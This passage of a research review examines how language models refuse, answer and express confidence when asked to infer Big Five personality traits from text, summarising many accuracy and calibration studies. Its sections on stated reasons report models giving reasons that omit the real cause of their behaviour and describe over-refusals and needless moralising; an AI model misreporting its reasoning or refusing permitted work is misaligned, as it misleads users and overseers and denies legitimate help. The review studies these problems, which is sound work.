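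Lack of evidence is the best documented of these reasons for Big Five requests. Lotfi and colleagues found it in ChatGPT's responses, as did Amin, Cambria and Schuller, and Di Cursi and colleagues found it in some of Phi-3's failures.

The objection about competence is weak when the task is rating personality. Scoring the IPIP questionnaire takes only addition, and friends and strangers rate one another's personalities in psychological studies without any training. The objection is stronger when the user wants something that requires a professional, such as a decision about whether a patient needs treatment. Even so, most of the small models Di Cursi and colleagues tested answered nearly every time when given a professional-sounding role, either "a psychological text classifier" or "an expert in Automatic Personality Prediction".

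Researchers seldom publish refusals of Big Five requests that cite the other three reasons, although they share the same concerns. Di Cursi and colleagues list privacy violations, manipulation in advertising and politics, and misuse in hiring, healthcare and justice in their discussion of ethics. They add that the technology could reinforce cultural biases and disadvantage marginalised groups. Panda and colleagues' instruction not to rely on stereotypes reflects the same worry.

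### Which of these reasons a request to speculate answers

A user who asks for speculation has accepted that the evidence may be thin and that no expert is giving an opinion. This almost completely answers the objection about competence but only partly answers the one about evidence, because a lower standard adds no information to the text.

OpenAI's system for ranking instructions leads to a similar division. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can adjust with an explicit instruction, whereas root rules apply whatever the user writes. "Speculate" is an explicit instruction about the sort of answer the user wants, but it shouldn't make any difference if the model sees the request as a serious violation of someone else's privacy.

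Consent has to come from the writer, and the user can't supply it by accepting a rougher answer. The user can claim that the writer agreed, but the model usually can't check this. Under the 2025 Model Spec, quoted text has no authority to instruct the model, so the model doesn't have to obey a pasted message that ends "please don't analyse this". But the request is good evidence of what the writer wants, and a model that considers the people affected would take it into account.

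Asking a model to guess can increase stereotyping. The less a text reveals about its writer, the more the guess depends on the model's assumptions about the writer's group. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability of high neuroticism to members of one group and 40% to members of another, which are odds of 1.5 and 0.67. A short statement that is 1.2 times as likely to come from someone high in neuroticism as from someone low in it would raise those odds to 1.8 and 0.8, or probabilities of about 64% and 44%. The model would then label one writer "high" and the other "low" for identical sentences. With a long diary that was six times as likely to come from someone high in neuroticism, the probabilities would be 90% and 80%, and the model would label both writers "high".

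A model that required strong evidence would abstain on the short statement and label both diaries "high". When told to speculate, it gives the two labels that differ only because of the group.

Asking a model to speculate hardly changes the risk of harmful use. An employer can sort a spreadsheet of speculated labels as easily as any other. If the word "speculate" makes the request sound like a game, it may even hide a purpose that would have justified a refusal.

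### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A refusal does not always reflect a decision by the model. OpenAI runs a separate classifier over transcripts of GPT-4o's audio conversations and blocks the output in certain high-severity categories. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also add instructions that users never see. If a dating app's developer has told the model not to discuss members' personalities, a user may get a polite remark about privacy when the actual cause was the developer's instruction.

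When the model does decide, its training may have shaped the explanation separately from the decision. Under the version of the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 mostly complied, while Claude models wrote longer refusals with comments that could seem judgmental. A longer explanation gives the user more to argue with, but it isn't necessarily more accurate about why the model refused.

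OpenAI admits that training can go wrong in a way that would produce this mismatch. A model may give the right outputs during training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those it trained on. For instance, a model trained on many refusals about private individuals might learn to refuse when phrases like "this person" appear alongside an upsetting subject. It could then refuse to discuss a user's own diary and say that it must protect other people's privacy, because refusals of this sort usually include that explanation.

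In two experiments, models gave reasons that left out the real cause of their behavior. In Ling and colleagues' logic test, an irrelevant extra option prompted many of the abstentions, but the models nearly always said the problems they skipped were unanswerable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Neither study looked at refusals to infer personality, but models probably don't explain those much more faithfully.

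The evidence from personality studies is weaker. Di Cursi and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failures to safety filters, but they don't say how many of its replies they read, and they don't print those replies. They also limited the small models to 20 tokens, roughly 15 English words, so Phi-3 had little room to explain what context it lacked.

A better way to check a stated reason is to remove the problem it describes and ask again. If the reason was that the text is too short, the researcher can supply fifty pages, and if it was that the writer hasn't consented, the researcher can say that the writer has. If the model answers after the relevant change, but not after an irrelevant one of similar length, the stated reason was probably true, or at least one of several. If the model still refuses, the reason may have been false, or the model may not have accepted the claim about consent. The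 objection about too little evidence is therefore the easiest to test, because the extra pages are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to take the researcher's word for them.

### Whether these refusals are excessive

OpenAI's own principles support much of the case against refusing. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's 2025 announcement of a new version, described the Spec's section on limits as a full account of the reasons its models should refuse. It endorsed intellectual freedom and included violations of privacy among the limits. A user who asks what their own writing suggests about their personality violates nobody's privacy, so a refusal would need some other justification from that list. OpenAI has also given an example of needless moralising, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company and the model breaks the Spec by insisting on an ethical justification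 first. Demanding a justification from someone who is curious about their own extraversion seems at least as unreasonable.

There are also practical objections to refusing. People often form impressions of one another from messages, so a user who gets a refusal will probably form one anyway, without the reservations a hedged answer would have included. If changing a verb in the request is enough to get an answer, refusals mostly stop users who don't know that. And if subjects such as domestic violence trigger refusals, as they apparently did with PaLM, people who write about the worst parts of their lives may be the least able to get help understanding what they have written.

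Defenders of refusal can reply that users often ask about text someone else wrote, and that a wrong label harms the writer, who isn't in the conversation to dispute it. A friend's hasty impression usually stays with the friend, whereas a company could run the same model on every application it receives and repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Even a refusal that is easy to get around may discourage casual misuse. Because the prompt rarely shows how someone will use the answer, the model has to respond in a way that works reasonably well for everyone who might send the same words.

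This reply is convincing when a recruiter asks a model to screen applicants by personality. It is weak when users ask about their own diaries, and it doesn't apply to the personas in Lotfi and colleagues' study, which were character sketches with no private life to protect. The most common difficult case falls between these, when a user submits a short statement by someone else without giving a purpose. The objection about evidence is usually enough there. The model can decline to label traits the text gives no clue about and hedge on the others, without accusing the user of anything. If the user then mentions a job interview, the model has a new reason to refuse.

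## Tests of accuracy against personality questionnaires

A model that abstains because a text is too short may still answer poorly when the text is long. In tests with thousands of words per person, models' scores correlated only loosely with people's own questionnaire answers. The average correlation ranged from about zero to 0.44, depending heavily on what the people were writing or talking about.

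### What a correlation means for a single label

Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 200 most recent status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users, about 3,400 words per person. The models scored the updates in batches of 20, three times each, and the researchers averaged the scores and compared them with the users' scores on a 100-item IPIP questionnaire. Across the five traits, the correlation averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, about as high as for older programs built specifically to infer personality. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26), though such small differences could be chance. Using more updates raised the correlations, but most came close to their maximum well before the 200th update.

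At a correlation of about 0.3, median splits of the model's scores and the self-reports give the same label to about 60 people in 100. That figure follows from a general formula. If the two sets of scores have a joint normal distribution, the chance that a person gets the same label both times is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Two scores with correlation r behave like the position of a random point measured along two lines, which cross at an angle whose cosine is r. The labels disagree only if the point falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. At r = 0 the lines are at right angles and the wedges fill half the circle, so the labels agree half the time. As r approaches 1, the wedges narrow to nothing and the labels almost always agree.

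Agreement of 75% would require a correlation of 0.71, and 90% would require 0.95. The questionnaires themselves don't reach 90%. The BFI-2 has a retest reliability of 0.76, so people who filled it in twice would get the same label about 77% of the time.

When a user asks for all five traits, and each label has an independent 60% chance of matching the self-report, all five would match for about 8 people in 100, compared with 3 in 100 if the labels were chosen by coin flip. It is therefore fair to call the answer "speculation" even when the model has read 3,400 words.

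Labels are more accurate for people whose inferred scores are far from the average. Under the same assumptions, someone whose inferred score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 93% of people, has a 69% chance of a self-reported score above the median.

### Results from posts, conversations, diaries and interviews

The highest average correlation comes from conversations in which the chatbot was trying to assess the participant's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with GPT-4 and then fill in the 60-item BFI-2. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots with different instructions, and GPT-4 later scored the transcripts. Its scores had an average correlation with the questionnaire results of 0.443 when the chatbot had been told to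 assess participants' Big Five traits without letting them know, 0.218 when it had been told to get acquainted with them, and 0.117 when it was an ordinary helpful assistant. Participants found the assessing chatbot about as natural and pleasant as the one told to get acquainted.

Newer models did no better on Facebook posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italian users who had answered a ten-item questionnaire. With both models and both years combined, correlations with the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion.

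Results were more encouraging when models scored people's spoken thoughts. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, tested seven commercial models on recordings of people saying whatever came to mind and on daily video diaries. The models were given instructions but no training on the task. Their scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including specially trained programs. The average of all seven models' scores matched best.

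In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used the same diary sample of 108 people, who each recorded roughly 1,800 words over about 15 one-minute entries. Six models rated the participants' psychiatric symptoms from these diaries, and the averaged ratings correlated 0.42 with the participants' own. These symptoms are not Big Five traits, although some, such as negative emotion, are closely related to them.

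A group at Kent State University got much weaker results from longer texts. Its papers all use the same interviews, in which firefighters, injured people, patients with multiple sclerosis, students and others talked about their previous day and about difficult or happy events. The 518 people in the analysis spoke an average of 2,955 words and filled in the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items per trait.

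*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models and found no correlation above 0.25 for any trait. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-5 mini and found the same maximum correlation. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) also trained some models on the interviews, but every correlation was still below 0.26.

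In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (October 2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini by training it further on 80% of the interviews together with the self-reports. On the remaining interviews, its agreement with self-reports reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it failed on openness (-0.14). GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, scored between -0.09 and 0.16. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised their models, and that models given only instructions did worst.

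I would be careful with the 0.72, if only because it rests on about 100 people.

Two training runs with identical settings gave correlations of 0.39 and 0.17 for extraversion. The interviews came from five earlier studies with different questions, so a trained model could learn to recognise which study a person was in. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than patients do, recognising the study would be enough to raise the correlation.

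Another result in the same paper fits this suspicion. A simpler method, which converts each transcript into a list of numbers and fits a regression, reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on 82 people but only 0.48 after training on 414. The group had earlier reported 0.07 with the same conversion tool and interviews. In any case, someone using an ordinary chatbot gets a model without this training, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

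The table gives average correlations for models given only instructions. The averages for the Italian users and the interviews are the means of the five published trait correlations.

| Study | Text | Model | Questionnaire | Average r | Same side of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a chatbot set to assess personality | GPT-4 | 60 items | 0.443 | 65% |
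| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | GPT-4 | 100 items | 0.31 | 60% |
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | GPT-3.5 | 100 items | 0.27 | 59% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a chatbot getting acquainted | GPT-4 | 60 items | 0.218 | 57% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 items | 0.174 | 56% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with an ordinary assistant | GPT-4 | 60 items | 0.117 | 54% |
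| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 items | 0.10 | 53% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-5 mini | 10 items | 0.01 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.26, just above the ceiling in the earlier interview papers, would give only 58%.

These percentages also overstate the models' accuracy, because they apply only when someone splits the model's scores at their own median. A chatbot judging a single person has no median to use. On the interviews, the models put up to 300 more people in the "high" group for agreeableness or conscientiousness than the self-reports did. On the Facebook updates, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people too low on the same two traits. Correlations don't measure this kind of error, but it affects the labels that users get.

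### Why the results differ

Accuracy depends heavily on what the text contains. Peters and colleagues used the same model and questionnaire for all three chatbots and assigned people to them at random, so the gap between 0.443 and 0.117 must come from the conversations. A chatbot can ask people how organised they are, which amounts to an informal questionnaire, so part of the 0.443 may reflect people answering similar questions in similar ways twice. People rarely give such answers in messages to a friend or a landlord.

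What people talk about can also mislead a model. One student in the Kent State interviews described a week full of recruitment events and time with friends, and the model scored the student's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, compared with a self-report of 2.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model mistook an unusual week for a lasting trait. Two weeks of diaries should average out some of this variation, which may be one reason the diaries worked better. But averaging over time can't explain why Wright and colleagues also did well with streams of thought.

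A short questionnaire lowers the correlation too, because its scores contain more random error. Researchers can estimate the correlation without that error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For agreeableness, the Italian questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.32, so a correlation of 0.14 becomes about 0.25. Marengo and colleagues quote corrected figures of 0.18 to 0.31 in their summary. Their 0.31 for openness looks as good as GPT-4's average on the older Facebook data, but it was 0.20 before correction.

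The same correction raises GPT-4.1 mini's best result on the interviews from 0.25 to about 0.30. It barely changes the correlations near zero, so the short questionnaire explains only part of the difference.

Text preparation may have lowered accuracy in one of the interview papers. Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and common English words from the transcripts before giving them to the models. The standard list of such words includes "I", "am" and "not", so "I am not nervous" would become "nervous". However, GPT-5 mini also did badly in the October 2026 paper, which kept the transcripts in conversational form.

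Changes to the prompt have not helped much. The Kent State group asked models to reason step by step about a speaker's tone and language before giving a score, with little or no gain in accuracy. Wright and colleagues had models answer questionnaire items as the person would. When the Kent State group tried a similar method, asking for the ten BFI-10 answers one by one, the correlations ranged from -0.18 to 0.27.

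Newer models aren't always more accurate, either. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every trait, but none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5 mini did worse on the interviews than GPT-4.1 mini, though the researchers had also revised the prompt slightly. Both are small, cheap models, and a stronger one might do better.

### When two chatbots agree

If a second chatbot gives the same personality label to a text, that is only limited evidence that the label is accurate. Marengo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for extraversion correlated 0.83 with each other, but their combined score correlated only 0.23 with the writers' self-reports. For neuroticism, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.13. The two models evidently respond to the same features of a text, and those features often have little to do with how the writers see themselves.

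Users learn even less about accuracy by asking the same chatbot again. On the interviews, repeated runs of GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly identical trait scores. GPT-4o's scores varied more on the Italian posts, but averaging ten runs made them very stable without making them accurate.

The inferences also persisted over time. When the researchers averaged the two models' scores, the averages from one year of posts correlated between 0.44 and 0.60 with those from the next. Marengo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models detect lasting traits, but it could partly reflect lasting posting habits. Someone who shares party photographs every summer would look extraverted every year, even if they rarely socialized the rest of the time.

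The overlap between models limits what averaging can achieve. If k models are equally accurate and each pair has a correlation of c, their average has a correlation with self-report of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

With r = 0.30 and c = 0.7, averaging seven models would give a correlation of 0.35, and adding more models would never raise it above 0.36. This fits both sets of results. Wright and colleagues got their best agreement by averaging seven models, whereas adding Gemini to GPT-4o raised the correlation for extraversion from 0.22 to 0.23 and left those for openness and conscientiousness unchanged.

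### Self-reports, friends and strangers

Some disagreements between a model's rating and a self-report may not be errors by the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that a self-report partly reflects a person's self-image. A surgeon who compares herself with her most meticulous colleagues may call herself disorganised, while her friends and emails suggest the opposite. A study that measures accuracy against her self-report will count a rating of "high conscientiousness" as an error.

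Other measures suggest that the models' ratings reflect more than how people see themselves. In the study by Wright and colleagues, the inferred traits also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Ringwald and colleagues found that, for every type of symptom their models rated, the ratings were related to the findings of clinical interviews by trainee psychologists.

Friends' ratings don't agree closely with self-reports either. Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of their users, and these correlated 0.30 with the self-reports on average, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.31 for the full sample. They conclude that the model is comparable to human observers, but a single correlation of 0.30 from 68 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.51, and the friends had answered only ten questions. Ringwald and colleagues use a higher benchmark, 0.43 to 0.45, for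 agreement between self-reports and ratings by people who know the person. Only the chatbot set up to assess personality reached that level.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a press release about the study by Wright and colleagues, suggests that AI understands people "maybe even better than your close family and friends". It later explains that the researchers did not test the models against friends or family. The claim relies on a comparison with earlier studies of other people.

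Strangers who read the same text would be a fairer comparison, since friends know things the text doesn't contain. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, from November 2026, describes such a test. Seventy people and seven language models wrote descriptions of themselves in German, and ten people and six chatbots rated the writers' traits. Both kinds of rater could draw conclusions about personality, but the chatbots rated the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. This difference in average ratings doesn't show which raters were better at telling the writers apart.

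### Text that a chatbot has rewritten

All of these tests assume that the words are the person's own. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined what happens when a language model has edited them. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 rewrite 2,348 essays by people with known Big Five scores, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They then took programs trained to infer personality from the original essays and ran them on the rewritten ones.

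Rewriting lowered the programs' average F1 score from 0.658 to 0.602. Random guessing would have scored 0.514, so rewriting removed about 39% of their advantage over chance. It also skewed their errors, making the programs more likely to label writers high in openness, high in agreeableness and low in extraversion.

Only some of the links between word use and personality remained after a chatbot rewrote the essays. In the original essays, openness was related to the use of long words, swearing and the word "I". After rewriting, the link with long words was no longer statistically significant, presumably because a chatbot gives everyone a similar vocabulary, but the other two remained. For conscientiousness, the link with negative-emotion words disappeared and the link with swearing persisted.

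A chatbot might lose less accuracy on rewritten text than these programs, which relied on patterns in the original wording. The rewrites mostly kept the meaning, so a text about money worries would still describe those worries after polishing. Sourati and colleagues did not test chatbots as judges, so how much accuracy a chatbot would lose is unknown.

Text written entirely by a chatbot may reveal little about the personality of the person who submits it. In the Mainz study, human raters scored language models' self-descriptions higher than people's on every trait, with an especially large gap for emotional stability, so a chatbot-written cover letter may make a job applicant seem unusually calm.

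## Short texts, rough guesses and stated confidence

Users who ask a chatbot about someone's personality usually give it a short text, such as a letter, a post or a few messages. With texts that short, the correlation between a model's answers and people's questionnaire scores mostly disappears, but the model's stated confidence falls much less.

### Four letters from each of 155 Czechs

In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) analysed letters by 155 people with a mix of gender, age and education similar to the Czech population's. Each person filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and wrote four letters of 180 to 200 words: a cover letter for a job they badly wanted, an invitation to a friend to join them on holiday, a complaint to the authorities about trouble at home, and an apology to someone they had let down. Someone close to each writer also filled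 in the questionnaire about the writer.

The researchers trained two people with degrees in other subjects to understand the Big Five, and the two then read all 620 letters and rated the writers. GPT-3.5 did the same in Czech, using the same scales. These ran from 0 to 4 for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and from 0 to 2 for the other two traits.

GPT-3.5's errors were mostly smaller than the human raters'. Its agreeableness scores differed from the self-reports by about 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.93 and 1.03 for the two humans. But guesses can have small errors just by staying near the average. Based on the published distribution of self-reports, a program that ignored the texts and gave everyone a 3 for agreeableness would have had an average error of only 0.62. Giving everyone a 2 for extraversion would have produced an average error of 0.83, compared with at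 least 0.96 for GPT-3.5.

The correlations with self-report, which here compare the order of the scores, show how little anyone learned from the letters.

| Trait | Person close to the writer | Human raters | GPT-3.5, four prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.13 and 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
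| Neuroticism | 0.42 | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.42 | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

Even with a correlation of 0.16, only about 55 labels in 100 would match if both sets of scores were split at the median. GPT-3.5 was competitive with the human raters, as Derner and colleagues say, but those raters did barely better than chance. People who knew the writers did much better, so the letters probably contained too little evidence.

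With each of the four prompts, GPT-3.5's scores correlated between 0.25 and 0.33 with self-reported conscientiousness on the holiday letters, and between 0.21 and 0.28 with self-reported agreeableness on the complaints. The agreeableness result makes sense because people can choose to complain politely or with hostility. Cover letters, the texts an employer is most likely to have, were among the least informative. None of GPT-3.5's 20 correlations on them was statistically significant, perhaps because all applicants have reason to sound organised and sociable.

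GPT-3.5 also showed a positivity bias, a tendency to give people more socially desirable traits than they report. It rated between 0 and 13 of the 168 letters by introverts as low in extraversion, depending on the prompt. Of the 200 letters by people high in neuroticism, it rated between 11 and 62 as high, while the human raters identified 120 and 81. It rated most letters by agreeable people as agreeable, but it did the same for most letters by disagreeable people. Derner and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback pushes models towards positive replies, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

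The four prompts differed in whether the instructions came before or after the letter and whether they included a description of the trait. GPT-3.5 gave fewer neutral scores when the instructions came last. With the instructions first, it rated 5% or 11% of the letters by very open people as high in openness, depending on whether the trait was described. With the instructions last, it rated 64% or 44% of the same letters as high. The correlation for openness stayed below 0.1 throughout, so the order mainly changed how often the model rated people as open. The researchers conclude that trait descriptions improved accuracy, but they reduced the average error in only two of ten comparisons.

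### Texts shorter than a letter

The invented statement about cooking and unpacked boxes has 47 words, about a quarter as many as a Czech letter. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested five models on single Facebook statuses averaging 17 words, course introductions by graduate students averaging 89, and student essays averaging 672. The models had to answer "high" or "low" for every trait.

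For the statuses, 4 of the 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In the introductions, only extraversion gave a repeated signal, with correlations of at most 0.24. All five traits were detectable in the essays, but GPT-5.4 mini's correlations were only 0.12 to 0.22. Wright and colleagues got better results from "brief" diaries, but those were much longer.

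One of Harbison and Goel's prompts told the models to make their "best inference" if the evidence was insufficient, and to mention this in the explanation. It had no consistent advantage over the plainer prompts. This is the closest available evidence on whether permission to guess improves a label, but the prompt also told the models to concentrate on writing style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that permission.

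A guess from thin evidence can be less accurate than assuming the person is average. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a test in which a model inferred the traits of 46 people from profiles based on their web browsing. Its average error was 0.945 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.836 when everyone was assigned the published population averages. The sample is small and the profiles came from browsing rather than writing, but the Czech letters showed the same pattern for extraversion and agreeableness.

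### Confidence that outlasts the evidence

If a model stated lower confidence when it had little evidence, users could ignore the weak labels and keep the rest. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested this by asking GPT-4o for a score on each trait, from -0.5 to 0.5, and a confidence value from 0 to 1. They used essays by 2,347 students, who had written whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, and Twitter messages by 294 people, most of whom had supplied 100.

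With the basic prompt, correlations with self-report ranged from 0.24 to 0.28 on the essays and from -0.04 (openness) to 0.26 (neuroticism) on the tweets. Adding descriptions of each trait's components made little difference on the essays but raised the correlation for conscientiousness on the tweets from 0.20 to 0.26.

The direction of the model's errors depended on the text. GPT-4o rated the essay writers far too high on neuroticism, at 0.375 on average compared with a self-reported -0.011, which is the opposite of a positivity bias. People who write down every passing thought for 20 minutes will probably include some worries, which are less common in holiday invitations and cover letters, and the model may have treated these as signs of a lasting trait.

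The confidence values were little help in telling accurate scores from inaccurate ones. On the tweets, GPT-4o gave its highest average confidence, about 0.8, to extraversion and openness, the two traits with the lowest correlations. On the essays, it was more confident when it gave someone a higher score, but those scores were, if anything, less accurate.

Piastra and Catellani then gave the model fewer and fewer of each person's tweets. The correlations fell towards zero for every trait. The model's stated confidence fell too, but remained fairly high even for conscientiousness and openness, where the correlation had nearly vanished. GPT-4o also tended to avoid a score of exactly zero, the middle of the scale, even though many people's self-reports lay there. The researchers conclude that the model fails to detect when a text is too short or unrepresentative to support an inference. Their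 evidence bears directly on short texts, but not on unrepresentative ones such as a recipe or a tenancy agreement.

### What "70% sure" should mean

A confidence of 0.7 in a score of 0.2 is hard to check, because nobody has specified how close the score must be to count as right. Confidence in a label is easier to check. Suppose "high" means above the median for a named group, and a model gives 100 such labels, each marked "70% sure". If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of them will be right. Chance alone could easily make it 62 or 78, but if only 55 are right, the model is overconfident.

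A model that gave every label 50% confidence and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. When evidence is weak, calibrated confidence has to stay low. Under the same assumptions as the median formula, at a correlation of 0.3 between a model's scores and self-reports, confidence of 70% or more is justified for only about one person in ten on any given trait. At a correlation of 0.1, it is justified for almost nobody.

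Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They also gave the models only a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked for a guess at the age at death and the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the real probability was about 10%. Over the whole task, however, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence against a real probability of 54.2%. So some models can give sensible odds about a stranger, at least when official life tables supply the background rates, but no equally good table links unpacked boxes to conscientiousness.

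*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on personality itself, measuring expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% sure of 60 labels and gets 60% of them right, and is 60% sure of another 40 and gets 55% of them right, the error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

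GPT-5.4's calibration error was 0.109 on Reddit posts and 0.326 on the student essays. The measure doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, but a gap of 33 percentage points between confidence and accuracy makes the stated confidence nearly useless. Lin and colleagues reduced these errors to 0.071 and 0.214 with a system that gives less weight to weak observations and uses past errors to adjust its confidence. The system can also return a set of possible score ranges, designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. The sets met that target but contained between two and three ranges on average, so the system often didn't narrow the answer to a single range.

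Better calibration added little information about the writers. On the essays, where the true labels were 0 or 1, the system reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 0.451 to 0.438. Answering 0.5 for everyone would have given an average error of 0.5.

### When a hedge carries information

Chatbots express their confidence to most users in words rather than percentages. Ending every personality reply with "this is only a guess" is accurate, but it doesn't help users tell which labels are more reliable. To do that, the wording has to vary with the evidence. The model should express more confidence after reading fifty pages of a diary than after one line, and more confidence about a trait the writer discusses than about one they never mention.

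In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined whether phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" reflect different levels of confidence within a model. They asked a model the same question repeatedly and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original. If "perhaps" signals more doubt than "probably", answers with "perhaps" should be contradicted more often.

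Across 13 models, the phrases differed little in this respect, and what a phrase indicated changed from task to task. Much of their apparent ranking came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, phrase rankings on different tasks correlated at 0.88 with unhedged sentences included, but only 0.27 without them. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from which phrase it chooses. GPT-4.1 mini's repeated runs on the Kent State interviews also showed that stable answers aren't necessarily accurate.

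Asking a model to speculate may remove even the useful contrast, because the request gives the model a reason to call every label a guess, whatever the text contains. Training could help. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches ranges of model confidence to hedging phrases according to how people usually understand those phrases. But a phrase that faithfully expresses GPT-4o's confidence about 100 tweets would still mislead readers, because the confidence itself is wrong.

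### Neutral scores and "unclear"

A model that can only answer "high" or "low" gives the same answer at 51% confidence as at 95%, so the user learns nothing about the evidence behind the label.

When evidence is thin, one remedy is a neutral score. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had one model rate the personality that another expressed in conversation, for example when playing a salesperson. Their prompt told the rater to choose 3 out of 5 if the evidence was "weak or unclear", and to note this in its justification. A user could give a chatbot the same instruction when asking about a person.

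However, the scale defines 3 as "Moderate (unclear or neutral)", so a 3 can mean either that the person is moderate on the trait or that the text gives too little evidence to tell. Someone whose long diary shows moderate extraversion gets a 3, and so does someone who wrote one line about the weather. Readers can tell these cases apart if they have the justification, but not from the scores alone.

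A group's average score can also differ from the midpoint of the scale. The Czech participants' average for agreeableness was 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a neutral 2 would have placed a writer below average for no reason. Among the graduate students in Harbison and Goel's study, 90% scored above the midpoint for openness. If a model has to give a number without evidence, the group's average is a better guess than the midpoint.

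A separate "unclear" option avoids both problems, as "no clues" did in Lotfi and colleagues' prompt. Models may choose it too readily, as Ling and colleagues found with "Unknown". A researcher can check for this by asking the model for the labels it withheld. If those labels are no more accurate than chance, the model was right to withhold them.

### A defensible speculation about the invented statement

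The invented statement is by someone still settling into a new city. Only one of its clues supports a label, and only weakly.

| Trait | What might point to it | What else could explain it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | Worry that the writer considers excessive | The cost of moving; modesty about a reasonable concern | Slightly more likely high |
| Extraversion | Quiet evenings (low); weekly football (high) | Few friends in the city yet; playing for the exercise | Unclear |
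| Conscientiousness | Unpacked boxes (low); a fixed weekly routine (high) | Long hours in a new job; a league that sets the day | Unclear |
| Agreeableness | Regular calls to a sister | Duty, habit or a sister who needs help | Unclear |
| Openness | Reading; moving to a new city | The job required the move, and the books could be of any kind | Unclear |

The worry about money is the best clue because it describes the writer's own tendency rather than a circumstance. If people above the median for neuroticism are 1.5 times as likely to write such a sentence as people below it, then, starting from even odds, there is a 60% chance that the writer is above the median. That ratio is a guess, and reaching 70% would require a ratio of about 2.3. Given the near-zero correlations for neuroticism on the Czech letters, even 60% may be too high.

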